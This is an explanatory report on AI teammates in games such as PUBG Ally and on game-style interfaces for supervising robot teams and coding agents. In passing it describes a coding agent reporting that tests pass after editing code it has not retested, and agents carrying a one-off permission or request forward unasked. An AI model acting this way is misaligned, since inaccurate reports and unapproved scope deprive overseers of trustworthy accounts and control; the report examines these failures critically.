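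Krafton's developers told NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology, that they had tried larger language models on remote servers, but the replies often came too late for a squad in combat. They chose a model with two billion parameters that runs on the player's graphics card, in the memory the game leaves free. They also keep most of the model's instructions the same from one turn to the next, so it can reuse earlier calculations and process only what has changed.

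*Full Spectrum Command* had a similar split in 2002 between software that planned and software that handled immediate actions such as ducking. Tencent has built another shooter companion with this split. Jing-Wen Yang of Tencent explains in Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders* that a language model may work out that a character "needs to take the high ground" but not how to get there safely or how to aim.

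Deciding which layer should handle each action is hard, and NVIDIA reports that Krafton needed many attempts to set this boundary. For example, reviving a fallen player could be a reflex, but the player must be able to override it by saying "leave me, get the sniper first".

### When the game does not wait

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models perform without a fast layer. In one test, four characters collected coins and hunted chickens while gun turrets fired at them. A separate copy of the same model controlled each character, and the copies couldn't communicate. In one version, the game paused until every copy had chosen an action. In the others, the game advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds, whether or not the copies had chosen.

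The team's score could range from 0 to 1:

| Controller | Typical response time | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,235 ms | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,459 ms | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 208 ms | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 95 ms | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based bot | Under 1 ms | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

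At the fastest setting, the game moved on about 80 steps while Gemini prepared one action. Gemini's shots hit 23% of the time, down from 82% when the game waited, because targets had moved by the time it fired. The smallest model in the table answered in a tenth of a second but scored nothing. The simple bot beat every model once the game stopped waiting for them.

The test heavily penalizes slow models. Each action lasted one step, and the character then stood still until the next action arrived, so Gemini's characters did nothing for most of the game. Almost any commercial game would at least keep the characters running between actions. The models are also older than today's best, and Wang and colleagues switched off their extended reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence for adding a fast layer than for keeping large models out of fast games.

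More deliberation made the delay worse. When one copy of Gemini controlled all four characters, it coordinated them better but took about one and a half times as long to respond, and this advantage disappeared at 40 milliseconds. Adding memory and several steps of reasoning raised its response time to almost six seconds. These additions improved its performance when the game waited for a response, but worsened it at the fastest setting.

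Gemini still came first when different models fought each other at that setting, but two of its four opponents were slow too, and the two fast ones played badly even when the game waited. Weak opponents may also have hidden some of Ella's faults in Krafton's test, because every opposing pair included an AI teammate.

*AutoPILOT* (2026) gives newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a way around the delay. The model writes a small program, called a controller, that keeps playing between the model's decisions. With controllers and macros, which are stored sequences of actions, the model got through an average of 659 steps of a game, compared with 77 without them. Krafton divides the work in the same way, but here the model writes the fast layer itself. A controller written during a match can't be tested before release, as Krafton's behaviour trees can.

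### A first-aid kit under fire

Suppose the player is badly hurt behind a wall, and Ella is shooting from behind a rock 20 metres away. The player says, "Ella, I need a first-aid kit." With invented times, the two layers might do the following:

| Time | Language model | Behaviour tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | Idle while the player speaks | Shoots at an enemy on the ridge |
| 2.0 s | Receives the request as text and checks Ella's items, the player's health and the fight | Keeps shooting |
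| 3.0 s | Orders a delivery and writes the line "I've got one, coming to you" | Leaves the rock and runs towards the player |
| 3.8 s | Idle, while the voice finishes the line | Comes under fire from a second enemy and runs back to the rock |
| 5.0 s | Idle | Shoots at the second enemy |

The player hears "coming to you" as Ella runs away. The promise was true when the model wrote it, and the behaviour tree correctly moved her out of danger. But the player may now leave the wall to meet her, or wait for a kit that isn't coming.

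Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, said the hardest technical problem was keeping Ally's speech and actions from conflicting, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. Fast action and natural conversation are each hard to program, and Ally has to do both at once.

In this example, the behaviour tree should signal the model when it abandons the delivery. Ally's design allows this, because game events can already trigger the model. Ella could then say, "Pinned down, stay there." Writing and speaking that line would take another second or two, so a recorded shout attached to the tree's "under fire" branch would be quicker. The squad in *Republic Commando* used recorded lines like this.

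Ella could also promise less by saying only "I've got one", which stays true whatever happens next. The player will see her coming if she comes. Once the second enemy is dead, she should either resume the delivery or say she has cancelled it, because the player still thinks the request stands.

### Checking before speaking

The language model gets information about the match by calling tools. Each tool uses the game's own data to return a short description of Ella, her teammate, nearby items or the fight. For example, a tool might return that Ella has 78% of her health and 24 of 30 bullets in her M416 rifle. The model chooses which tools to call, and its instructions are to treat the results as the only truth about the current match.

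Krafton also trained the model to check the game data again instead of relying on what it had read earlier. A larger model wrote example replies that did this, and the small model learned to imitate them. F.A.C.U.L. uses game data mainly to work out which object the player means, whereas Ally also uses it to keep its own statements accurate.

A fact can still go out of date after Ella checks it and before she finishes saying it. A rifle that fires ten rounds a second uses 24 bullets in 2.4 seconds, about as long as Ella needs to check the number and say it. She can safely tell the player which rifle she has, but during a fight "I'm running low" is a better report than an exact count.

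A coding agent has the same problem when it reports that all tests pass but last ran them before its latest edit. Rerunning the tests just before reporting would fix this, as long as the agent doesn't change the code afterward.

### One map and one mode

Krafton limited Ally to a single map, Sanhok, and to the two-player mode. Its developers sorted items into those Ella can use, those she can recognise but not use, and those that don't exist in this mode. They gave the larger model a fixed description of the map's landmarks, the items and Ella's abilities, from which it wrote the training examples. The small model can look up details of weapons and rules in a dictionary that Krafton prepared.

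With a complete list, Ella can turn down a request accurately. The assistant in Ubisoft's *Teammates* directed a reporter to health packs that the demo didn't contain. A model given a list of the items that exist should make that mistake less often, and one told which items it can't use is less likely to promise to use them.

The limits also make the results hard to generalise. Another map would need new landmarks and new training examples. In a four-player squad, Ella would also face decisions that don't arise in a pair, such as which of two players to help first.

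### How a request becomes a habit

Ally keeps a short-term memory of the current match and a long-term memory of each player, including their name, preferred weapons, favourite landing spots and notable moments from earlier matches. One tester asked Ally in their first match to look out for a Beryl rifle. From the next match onwards, Ally looked for one without being asked.

Ella had treated a single request as a standing order. This saves the player from repeating it, and Krafton reports that such moments made players treat Ally as a lasting teammate. But this player never said that the request should last, whereas a *Final Fantasy XII* player writes each rule and can read it in a list. If the player wanted a Beryl only for that match, Ella may now spend time searching for a rifle they no longer want, and they may not know why.

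Ella could prevent this by saying at the start, "I'll look for a Beryl again, unless you want something else." A list of remembered preferences that the player can edit would help with older ones.

An unwanted rifle does a player little harm. At work, agents should remember preferences and permissions differently. If a developer asks for short summaries on Monday, the agent can reasonably keep writing them on Tuesday. If the developer lets it skip the security tests on Monday because of a deadline, it should ask before skipping them again on Tuesday.

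### When a companion should speak

*CoPlay* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied when a companion should speak, using recordings of nine games that ranged from mahjong to the team battle game *Honor of Kings*. Three AI models marked events that deserved a remark. Pan and colleagues kept an event only if at least two models had marked it and three human reviewers all agreed. They then gave each remaining event a window of a few seconds in which a remark would still be useful.

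Half of the windows lasted six seconds or less. Those that required a remark covered only 7.4% of the recordings, or about a minute and a half of a 20-minute session. The share ranged from 0.8% in the farming game *Stardew Valley* to 27% in the card game Dou Dizhu, so a companion that talks the right amount in one game would talk too much or too little in another.

A companion that talked constantly would speak in every window, so Pan and colleagues compared each model with a random speaker that made the same number of remarks. If a model speaks in 70 of 100 windows and the random speaker would speak in 30, the model leads by 40 percentage points. The best of eight general-purpose models led by 28 points. CoPlayer, which Pan and colleagues trained for the task, led by 43.7.

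The final stage of training improved CoPlayer's timing, raising the share of windows it hit by about 12 points, but roughly doubled its interruptions. CoPlayer still missed 31% of the windows it observed.

Answering questions in time was also difficult for general-purpose models. Even the best one gave complete, useful advice before the deadline only 29% of the time. Part of the delay came from sending requests over the internet, which supports Krafton's decision to run its model on the player's computer.

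Nobody in the recordings could hear the companion, so the study can't show whether a well-timed remark improves play or how much an interruption annoys players. None of the nine games is a shooter. CoPlayer also talks without acting in the game, so it never has to match its words to actions.

Timing is harder still because Ella can say only one thing at a time. If an enemy appears while she is talking about a rifle scope, she has to delay the warning or interrupt herself. Warnings should be able to interrupt anything, and answers should be able to interrupt small talk. The game should discard any remark that goes out of date before Ella can say it, because "enemy on your left" can send the player the wrong way if she says it three seconds late.

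A companion can also focus on timing its remarks well and neglect to answer simple questions. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) tested an agent for Werewolf, a game of discussion and bluffing, that weighed whether each of its thoughts was worth saying. Ten participants gave it higher average ratings than a simpler agent on all six scales, yet four preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the new one and three saw no difference. Their most common complaint was that the new agent failed to answer direct questions. The suggested fix is to have the agent take fewer steps before answering them. Ten participants are too few to show which agent is better, but it is clearly a problem if a companion stays silent when the player asks for help.

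### What 40,000 matches measured

To train and test Ally, Krafton rented entire internet cafés and had more than 1,000 *PUBG* players play about 40,000 matches with it, according to Inven Global. The company kept installing improved versions so that the data reflected the latest one.

Krafton first judged each version with a weighted formula that combined measures of conversation and action, but the testers ranked the versions quite differently. The formula's ranking depends on the weights, which somebody had to guess. Suppose version A scores 9 out of 10 for its actions and 5 for its conversation, while version B scores 7 and 8. If actions count for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.8 to 7.3. If both count equally, B wins by 7.5 to 7.

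Krafton then released several versions with each update, collected feedback and adjusted the weights to match what players valued. That makes sense for entertainment, because a formula that mainly rewarded winning could have ranked an unpopular teammate first. Kwak (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, quotes Sung Jun-sik, who leads Krafton's research on AI for games, as saying that players dislike bots that play too well.

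However, players can rank only what they notice. If Ella forgets the first-aid kit and the pair wins anyway, her rating may not drop, and a formula fitted to the ratings will then give the forgotten kit little weight. Krafton also ran automated checks of whether Ally used its tools properly and whether its speech matched its actions. These checks can catch contradictions that players miss, and they matter more for agents used for work, where a missed contradiction can cause damage later.

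### Would players recommend Ella?

The PUBG Ally Team described the system in a 2026 paper, *PUBG Ally: A conversational embodied agent as an AI teammate*. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 39,000 sessions. It also reports that, among surveyed players whose participation the game's records confirmed, positive answers about recommending Ally outnumbered negative ones by 25.1 percentage points.

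Very different results can produce a gap of 25 points. It could mean that 55% of players would recommend Ella, 30% would not and 15% are undecided, or that 30% would, 5% would not and 65% are undecided. The first case has six times as many unhappy players, while most players in the second are indifferent, so each would call for different improvements.

The players were also unrepresentative of *PUBG*'s audience. They needed an NVIDIA RTX graphics card with at least 8GB of memory, according to tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live*. They had also chosen to try an AI teammate, and people who hate the idea probably stayed away. TechRadar's writer was "not impressed so far" in a headline from the start of the beta, but that was a first impression, not a test of how often Ella failed.

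Novelty may also have helped, because the beta lasted only two weeks. Luo and colleagues caution that official descriptions of systems like this don't establish a lasting benefit to players.

Even a representative survey a year later would mainly measure whether players liked Ella. It wouldn't show how much they relied on her, whether they won more often with her, or whether they knew which jobs to trust her with.

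Krafton could measure some of this by recording each request, Ella's reply and what she then did. The share of promised kits that she never delivered would give a failure rate. Asking players right after the match whether they got what they asked for would show how many of those failures they noticed.

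## Game-style interfaces for teams of robots

Robots often have to work in places nobody has mapped, whereas Krafton can limit Ella to one map that its developers know completely. Designers of controls for robot teams have still borrowed a good deal from games, hoping to benefit from interfaces that millions of players have already tried.

### Patterns from successful games

In *Video Game Interface Design Patterns to Facilitate Human-Agent Teaming*, Sepich, Talyat and colleagues (2023) analysed games in which people work with software agents, from virtual players in sports games to strategy advisers in combat games. They looked at how several successful games handled the same difficulty and wrote up the solutions as 25 design patterns. A design pattern describes a recurring problem and a solution in terms general enough for other designers to reuse.

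The patterns cover planning, spatial orientation, task management and communication, among other themes. *Capability and Interface Assessment of Gaming Technologies* (Gacy, 2011), an earlier survey of games written for the US Air Force, has a concrete example of each. Gacy wanted ideas for helping one operator control several drones, so he built a database of games and then examined a few closely.

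Gacy's planning example is *Supreme Commander*, a strategy game with very large maps. The player sets a path for a group of units and can show or hide it later. This keeps the map uncluttered and works well for a player who remembers why the units are going there. Gacy suggests that a drone operator watching a mission somebody else planned would also need to see the path's purpose, when the drones set off and which of them are following it.

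The same game helps players stay oriented. They can zoom smoothly from a single vehicle out to the whole map, which lets them see how the close-up fits into the surrounding area. They can also open two maps side by side, but it is hard to tell how the maps relate if they show different areas. Gacy proposes a small overview map that links the two.

For task management, Gacy describes Decursive, an add-on for the online role-playing game *World of Warcraft*. It shows each team-mate as a small coloured square. When a team-mate suffers a harmful effect, the square changes colour and the add-on prepares the remedy for the player to approve. The squares appear in a fixed order, with the player first, then the player's group, then everyone else. Gacy suggests sorting them by how serious the problem is, which would suit a robot team better, since a fallen robot is a more serious problem than a dirty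 camera.

Gacy uses StarCraft as a partly negative example of communication. Units answer when the player selects them and again when they receive an order, but the reply identifies only the unit's type. This is a minor nuisance with 40 identical soldiers, but an operator with six identical drones on different missions could send the wrong one and not learn of the mistake from the reply. Units also don't announce when they finish or take a long detour. Gacy would confirm orders visually, because the operator is already looking at the drone, and save sounds for departures from the plan.

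*I See You!* (Rueben, Horrocks and colleagues, 2022) draws on video games for the narrower problem of how an interface can show what an agent sees. In *Uncharted 4*, for example, markers warn the player of an enemy's growing suspicion. A robot's supervisor would similarly want to know whether the robot has seen a hole in front of it.

### Does a hit game prove its interface works?

Sepich and colleagues suggest only that good teamwork between people and agents "may contribute" to the success of some games. Their caution is justified, because a game can also sell well because people like its story or art, or because their friends already play it.

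Studying only successful games makes this worse. Suppose 18 out of 20 hit strategy games have a minimap, and so do 18 out of 20 failed ones. Someone who studied only the hits could conclude that the minimap helped them succeed. The minimap may still be useful, but the games' sales aren't evidence of that.

Gacy did look at one poorly received game, *Raven Squad*, which lets the player command soldiers from above and switch at any time to fighting as one of them. Drone operators also need to switch between supervising a team and flying one aircraft, but few games include this kind of switch. Reviewers found *Raven Squad* confusing. Gacy thinks players lost track of the situation when they switched, and recommends marking clearly which unit the player now controls. One game proves little, but this one points to a specific problem that a designer can test.

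Games also differ from robot interfaces in aiming to keep players involved. *World of Warcraft* restricts add-ons that act entirely by themselves, so Decursive has to wait for the player's click. That makes sense in a game, but a designer who copied the click into a robot interface would make the supervisor approve every routine repair. Gacy concluded that games keep players continuously engaged even when this somewhat harms the mission, whereas it can be fine for a drone operator to sit idle for a while. He found games less directly useful than he had hoped, partly for this reason and partly because his survey covered many of them superficially.

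### Calling a play

In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose that a supervisor should be able to direct machines the way a captain directs a basketball team. The team practises its plays beforehand, so the captain can start a complicated movement by calling out its name.

This requires the supervisor and the software to share a model of the work, a hierarchy in which each task breaks down into smaller ones. The supervisor can then give an order at any level and leave everything below it to the software.

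Suppose a supervisor has four drones and needs to find a leaking drum in a warehouse. The play "search the building" might contain three tasks: divide up the floor, search each area and report what turns up. The supervisor could then give any of these orders:

- **The play alone.** "Search the building." The software assigns the areas and plans the routes.
- **The play with a detail filled in.** "Search the building, and send drone 3 to the loading bay." The software plans around that choice.
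- **The play with a restriction.** "Search the building, but stay out of the cold store."
- **A single movement.** The supervisor sets drone 3's route by hand, point by point, while the others continue the play.

*Full Spectrum Command* had a similar library of tasks, but its player could give orders only to whole platoons. With a playbook, a supervisor can give a broad order and then a more specific one, or the reverse. A supervisor in a hurry can call the play and add details later, or take over one drone when it reaches an awkward corner.

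Miller, Funk and colleagues had earlier designed such an interface for several teams of vehicles, described in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002). Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning drone missions and argue that delegation can improve performance while keeping the workload manageable. The prototype shows that a playbook is feasible, but an experiment is needed to test whether it helps.

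Somebody also has to keep the plays up to date. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reviews several decades of military planning software and finds a common weakness. The programs worked well once their makers had described the problem precisely, but each new vehicle or tactic required long and expensive manual changes. A playbook would probably have the same weakness. For example, if a team writes "search the building" for wheeled robots and later buys drones, the play may still have no step for looking on top of the shelves.

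### Capture the flag with eight robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Participants could use plays, which set off automated behaviour, or steer robots manually by setting points for them to drive to. Some versions of the interface allowed both.

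The study had three experiments:

| What the experiment examined | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Plays against an opponent who might attack or defend unpredictably | More successful missions, completed faster |
| Plays, manual control or both | Best performance with both, but slightly higher reported workload |
| Eight interfaces that differed in how much an order covered and how many robots it applied to | Flexible interfaces did better with four robots, but not with eight |

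Plays work well against an unpredictable opponent. If the other side suddenly attacks, the supervisor can call one defensive play instead of redirecting the robots one by one. Manual control is still useful when no play quite fits, which is probably why participants did best with both.

The result for eight robots is the most useful to a designer, because it shows a limit to the benefit of flexibility. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people more ways to give an order, and choosing between them takes time. Suppose each robot needs a new order every 20 seconds. Choosing and giving an order takes 2 seconds with plays alone and 3 seconds with a flexible interface, but the flexible interface produces better orders. With the flexible interface, four robots need 12 seconds of attention in every 20, which leaves time to spare, but eight need 24 seconds, so the supervisor keeps falling further behind.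 With plays alone, eight robots need 16 seconds, and the supervisor can keep up.

These times are invented, and something else may have caused the effect. But *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) also treats flexibility and mental workload as a trade-off, using a computer model of people playing RoboFlag. A designer could respond by reducing the choices as the team grows, such as by offering only plays when several robots need attention and restoring manual control when fewer do.

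RoboFlag was a simulation, so losing a robot cost the participants nothing outside the game.

### One supervisor for a team underground

Between 2018 and 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots explored unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground buildings to find hidden objects and report their positions. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots. In the final, a pit crew of four could help prepare the robots but couldn't see their data or control them.

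*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface used by Team CoSTAR, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led. The team usually sent in four to six robots, some four-legged and some wheeled. Its supervisor had 30 minutes to set up and then 30 or 60 minutes to explore.

In the earlier Urban Circuit, the supervisor had to switch between two computers, each with its own mouse and keyboard. One showed the robots' condition in a web browser, and the other ran RViz, which showed their positions on a three-dimensional map. A member of the pit crew read tasks from a paper checklist and told the supervisor what to do next.

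For the final, Kaufmann and colleagues put everything on one screen. They drew on strategy games such as *StarCraft* and *Age of Empires*, whose players constantly switch between managing the whole map and rescuing one unit. In the expanded map view, the map fills the middle of the screen, with other information around the edges. Clicking a robot's status card moves the view to that robot, and another shortcut zooms back out to the whole map. Keyboard shortcuts speed up frequent actions.

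A card flashes red when its robot has fallen over, is low on battery or needs help. Each robot has more than 30 sensor readings and status indicators, so the interface combines them into one overall status and puts the most critical problem first. The space bar in *StarCraft* doesn't rank alerts this way.

A strategy game player normally selects a unit and then clicks on its destination. Kaufmann and colleagues also let CoSTAR's supervisor start with the destination, by clicking on the trail of safe points that the robots had built up and then choosing a robot from a menu. That robot didn't have to be on the screen, so the supervisor could keep looking at the destination.

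Kaufmann and colleagues also adapted a method from the developers of *Age of Empires* for their own short development cycles. Those developers had improved the game's interface through rapid rounds of testing and repair.

### What the assistant took over

The pit crew shrank from nine members to four after the Urban Circuit, and lifting one robot into place takes at least two people. The team could no longer spare someone to read out the checklist, so it built a software assistant called Copilot.

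The first version of Copilot kept track of tasks, but the supervisor still had to start most of them, do parts of them by hand and confirm the result. Kaufmann and colleagues found that people had less to remember but one more system to operate. Copilot showed the next four tasks in a scrolling list, which became awkward as robots were added and tasks had to be done out of order.

The improved Copilot did more of the work itself. Its steps were roughly these:

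1. The supervisor selects the robots for the mission, and Copilot generates the tasks for each one.
2. A planner schedules them, taking into account how long each lasts and which others must come first. It updates the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, or when a task runs late or the supervisor changes the plan.
3. Before each task, Copilot checks that the necessary conditions hold. It then carries out the task and checks the result.
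4. If a task fails, Copilot tries again several times and allows more time. If it still fails, Copilot reports it to the supervisor.

When the schedule becomes impossible, the planner relaxes some deadlines, and in serious cases it notifies the supervisor, who can then change the strategy. A person has to press the power button on each robot, and the supervisor has to approve sending it into the course, but the robot then drives in automatically.

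Copilot's tasks now appeared beside the robot they concerned instead of in a separate part of the interface. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this helped the supervisor trust the system enough to leave a robot alone until a critical task came up. They measured how the supervisor used the screen but didn't test whether this trust matched the robots' reliability.

### Faster launches and faster reviews

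The team tried the system in disused subway tunnels in Los Angeles, at the lava beds in northern California and in a limestone cave in Kentucky. Kaufmann and colleagues then analysed screen recordings and logs from three runs in the final competition and compared them with three runs from the Urban Circuit.

| Measure | Urban Circuit | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending robots into the course | More than 5.5 minutes per robot on average | Six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds in one run |
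| Use of RViz | More than half the time | Almost none in two runs, some in the third |
| Reviewing one possible object | About 90 seconds | Target of 15 seconds |
| Pit crew | Nine people | Four people |

At the old rate, launching six robots would have taken at least 33 minutes, longer than a 30-minute mission. In the other two runs of the final, the first three robots also entered at a rate of at least one a minute.

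Copilot probably contributed more to this improvement than the game-style screen, because it automated much of the preparation. However, the team introduced both between the competitions, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The team also had more practice by the final, and the courses were different. The smaller pit crew makes the improvement more impressive, since fewer people were available to fix problems.

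The faster reviews are more plausibly due to borrowing from games. The robots' software flagged possible objects, and the supervisor had to decide which to submit. The old process took too many clicks. The supervisor zoomed in on images, checked the object's position in RViz and typed in three coordinates to correct mistakes. In the new process, the supervisor could drag the object to the right place on the map, much as a player positions a building, and use keyboard shortcuts for the rest.

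The time saved allowed Kaufmann and colleagues to make the robots' software flag objects detected with lower confidence. The supervisor could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. For example, 30 minutes is enough for 20 reports at 90 seconds each, or 120 at 15 seconds each. Each team had a limited number of submissions, so the extra reports helped only if the supervisor could recognise the false ones. The study gives the speed of the reviews but no error rate.

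Combining everything on one screen also had a disadvantage. The new interface didn't show maps of the risks that the robots perceived around them, so the supervisor went back to RViz for these in the last run. The supervisor didn't need the maps while the robots behaved normally, but did need them to find out why something had gone wrong. A simplified display should keep such details a click away.

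### How much work is a larger team?

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to reduce the supervisor's workload but didn't measure it in the competition. They planned a structured assessment for later work and hoped eventually to estimate workload from wearable sensors, so that Copilot could account for it when scheduling tasks. Spending less time switching between programs may have made the job easier, but a supervisor can still be overloaded while looking at a single screen.

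A mission with four robots had about 60 tasks during setup and launch, or 15 per robot. Spread over the half hour of setup, that is one task every 30 seconds. The team deployed up to 11 vehicles at once in field tests. At 15 tasks each, these would require roughly 165 tasks, or one about every 11 seconds. No supervisor could read instructions, do the work and confirm the result that often, so a team of that size is practical only if software completes most of the tasks.

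In the competition, CoSTAR preferred six robots although the interface could handle more, mainly because more robots could have overloaded the network when those that had been exploring out of contact regained a link and sent back their findings. Kaufmann and colleagues also counted the lower workload as an advantage. The fan-out estimate assumes that the supervisor's attention limits the number of robots, but here the main limit was the network, so the choice of six doesn't show how many robots one person could manage.

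Gacy reported in 2011 that each military drone needed at least one operator, and that the work was demanding enough to limit many shifts to two or three hours. A supervisor who can manage six robots for an hour might not be able to do so for a whole working day.

An average workload can also hide the risk of sudden failure. In *Missile Command*, an arcade game in which the player shoots down missiles aimed at cities, good players often get through many levels without a loss and then lose nearly every city in the next. Gacy explains that one mistake makes the next more likely. A player who loses a missile base has fewer shots left, falls behind and lets more missiles through.

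Robot teams could fail in the same way. Suppose that while a supervisor spends a minute freeing a stuck robot, a second robot waits for approval and a third drives into a dead end and runs down its battery. The third robot's problem is now harder to fix. A useful study of workload would therefore report the longest period of overload and what went wrong afterwards, as well as the average workload.

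Gacy suggests giving people extra help just after a mistake. The falling-block game *Tetris* shows players the next piece. After a bad move, it could show the next two pieces or recommend where to put them, until the player recovers. An assistant like Copilot could similarly delay the next launch when the supervisor has left several alerts unanswered.

Supervisors can overload themselves by concentrating on one robot. Players of *Raven Squad* felt more in control when they fought as a single soldier, even though they had less control over the rest of the squad. Gacy warns that drone operators might make the same mistake. Taking over one robot feels productive because it responds at once, and the other robots' problems are out of view.

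### When the robot is out of contact

A *StarCraft* player always knows where their own units are, and orders reach them immediately. Underground, rock blocks radio signals, so robots can lose contact with their supervisor. CoSTAR's robots could carry small communication relays and drop them along the way. The map showed signal strength, and the supervisor could choose where a robot should drop one. Even so, robots explored areas beyond the network's reach.

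When a robot is out of contact, its icon shows its last reported position. If the robot drives at half a metre per second and has been silent for four minutes, it could be up to 120 metres from there. It could also have fallen ten seconds after its last message. An interface should show the age of the report and how far the robot could have travelled since then, because an ordinary icon makes old information look current.

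Unlike a *Close Combat* player, the supervisor also can't repeat an order to find out why a robot isn't responding. The robot needs a standing order before it leaves, such as "if you have had no contact for ten minutes, return to the last place where you had a signal". Nobody can override that order until the robot comes back, whereas a *Final Fantasy XII* player can override a bad gambit during the fight. The supervisor therefore has to choose the autonomy setting for the worst stretch of the route before seeing that stretch.

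When the robot returns, it delivers all its reports at once. If it has flagged 12 possible objects, reviewing them at 15 seconds each takes three minutes, and the other robots have to wait. The interface could reduce the wait by showing urgent reports first and holding the rest until the supervisor has time.

### When the map is wrong

A game stores every position exactly, so a label above a soldier's head always belongs to that soldier. Robots have to estimate their positions, and the estimates contain errors. Gacy warns that small errors in label placement may confuse the operator when a real display puts labels over a crowded scene.

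If a robot's estimate of its position drifts by one metre for every 100 metres it travels, the estimate could be six metres off after 600 metres. If two tunnels run four metres apart, the map may show the robot in the wrong one, and a supervisor's order to turn left could send it into a wall. Pointing reliably identifies a target in *Republic Commando*, but here it identifies only a place on the map. The interface could show the robot's camera image next to the chosen spot so that the supervisor can check that they match before giving the order.

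CoSTAR's supervisor could correct an object's position by dragging it. This works if the error is visible in the image, which is less likely in a long tunnel that looks the same throughout.

### When a mistake breaks the robot

CoSTAR had a few expensive robots and, unlike a *StarCraft* player, couldn't easily replace the ones it lost. In its last run, it had to send in two backups to make up for failures. So it makes sense that the supervisor had to approve each launch, although requiring the same approval before every move would make a strategy game tedious.

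The team couldn't rehearse everything in simulation either. Its computers could simulate only two robots at full speed, or three at reduced speed. Real robots also had loose cables and sensors that didn't switch on, and tasks took different amounts of time than they had in simulation.

Copilot's automatic retries suit problems such as a sensor that doesn't start, because a failed attempt usually leaves the robot as it was. They would be dangerous for a robot that has just slipped at the edge of a drop. Designers need to know what state a failed attempt leaves the robot in before they let software retry a task. If that is unclear, the robot should stop and send a picture if it still has a signal.

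## Game-style interfaces for coding agents

A coding agent's failed attempt usually does less damage than a robot's fall, because the developer can throw the changes away. Designers can therefore experiment more freely, and some have turned the developer's screen into a strategy game or a cartoon office. These interfaces make it easier to see which agent needs attention. It is less clear whether they help developers check the agents' work, which is a slower job.

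### AgentCraft: sessions as units, files as rooms

In the conference talk *AgentCraft*, Salomon (2026) presents a tool of the same name and argues that anyone can start dozens of agents but that the person directing them becomes the bottleneck. Strategy game players have practised dividing their attention among dozens of units, and Salomon built AgentCraft to use that skill.

Each unit on AgentCraft's map is a live session of a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The tool finds sessions already running on the computer and can start new ones. The developer selects a unit and gives it an order by text, voice or image. In an earlier version of the talk, Salomon showed a map in the style of *Warcraft III*, where heroes represented the main agents and peons represented the helpers that those agents start. Buildings hold other tools, such as a menu of plugins.

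The map also shows how the code is organised, with each directory as an area and each file as a room. A unit's position shows which file it is working on. A side panel summarises what each agent is trying to do, and a list records which agent changed what and when. Two units in the same room may be about to overwrite each other's work. Salomon suggests a heat map to show these collisions and says the tool could prevent them, but doesn't explain how.

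A developer can cycle quickly through agents that need a plan approved or a question answered, much as a *StarCraft* player cycles through idle workers. Salomon managed more agents this way, "but only for a short amount of time". Keeping so many ideas in mind was tiring, and someone still had to visit every agent that got stuck.

Salomon therefore handed over more of the work to agents. In "quests", agents look for useful jobs, such as tidying or testing code, and the developer clicks a button to start one. In a "campaign", the developer gives only a broad goal. Agents break the goal into tasks and present a plan, all inside a container that isolates them from the rest of the computer. Another agent then supervises the work. Salomon has also had agents scan Twitter every day for ideas and build them without being asked.

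This leaves the developer with many finished changes to review. AgentCraft bundles each set of changes with the tasks, the reasons for them, and screenshots and videos of the result. Salomon proposes spending less time on plans and letting agents build something ten times, so that the developer can pick the best version. That approach would work well for the look of a web page, which a person can judge at a glance, but poorly for a payment system, because all ten versions could look right in screenshots while the code charges the wrong amount.

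The talk demonstrates these features but doesn't measure their benefits. Salomon's remark about managing more agents for a short time is the closest it comes to a result, and it concerns only one user, the tool's designer.

### ParallelPilot: borrowing from managers

After their interviews, Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool with no map or units that draws on research into supervising machines and on the habits of people who manage others. One engineering manager they interviewed treated check-ins with agents like daily meetings with junior staff, asking whether the approach made sense as well as whether the work was progressing.

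The developer pastes in "tickets", short descriptions of jobs. A language model looks for jobs that would change the same file or depend on another job's result. It then proposes how many agents to use and in what order they should work. If two jobs change the same file, for example, one agent might do both in turn. The developer can edit the plan.

A dashboard shows each job as a card while the agents work. The card turns yellow and blinks when an agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. It turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, but the job counts as done only after the developer inspects and confirms the result. A log keeps a summary of each session for developers who have lost track.

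Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small apps, a dating app and a shopping app, with six tickets per app. They used ParallelPilot for one app and only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant, for the other. The researchers varied the order and which app went with which tool.

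| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

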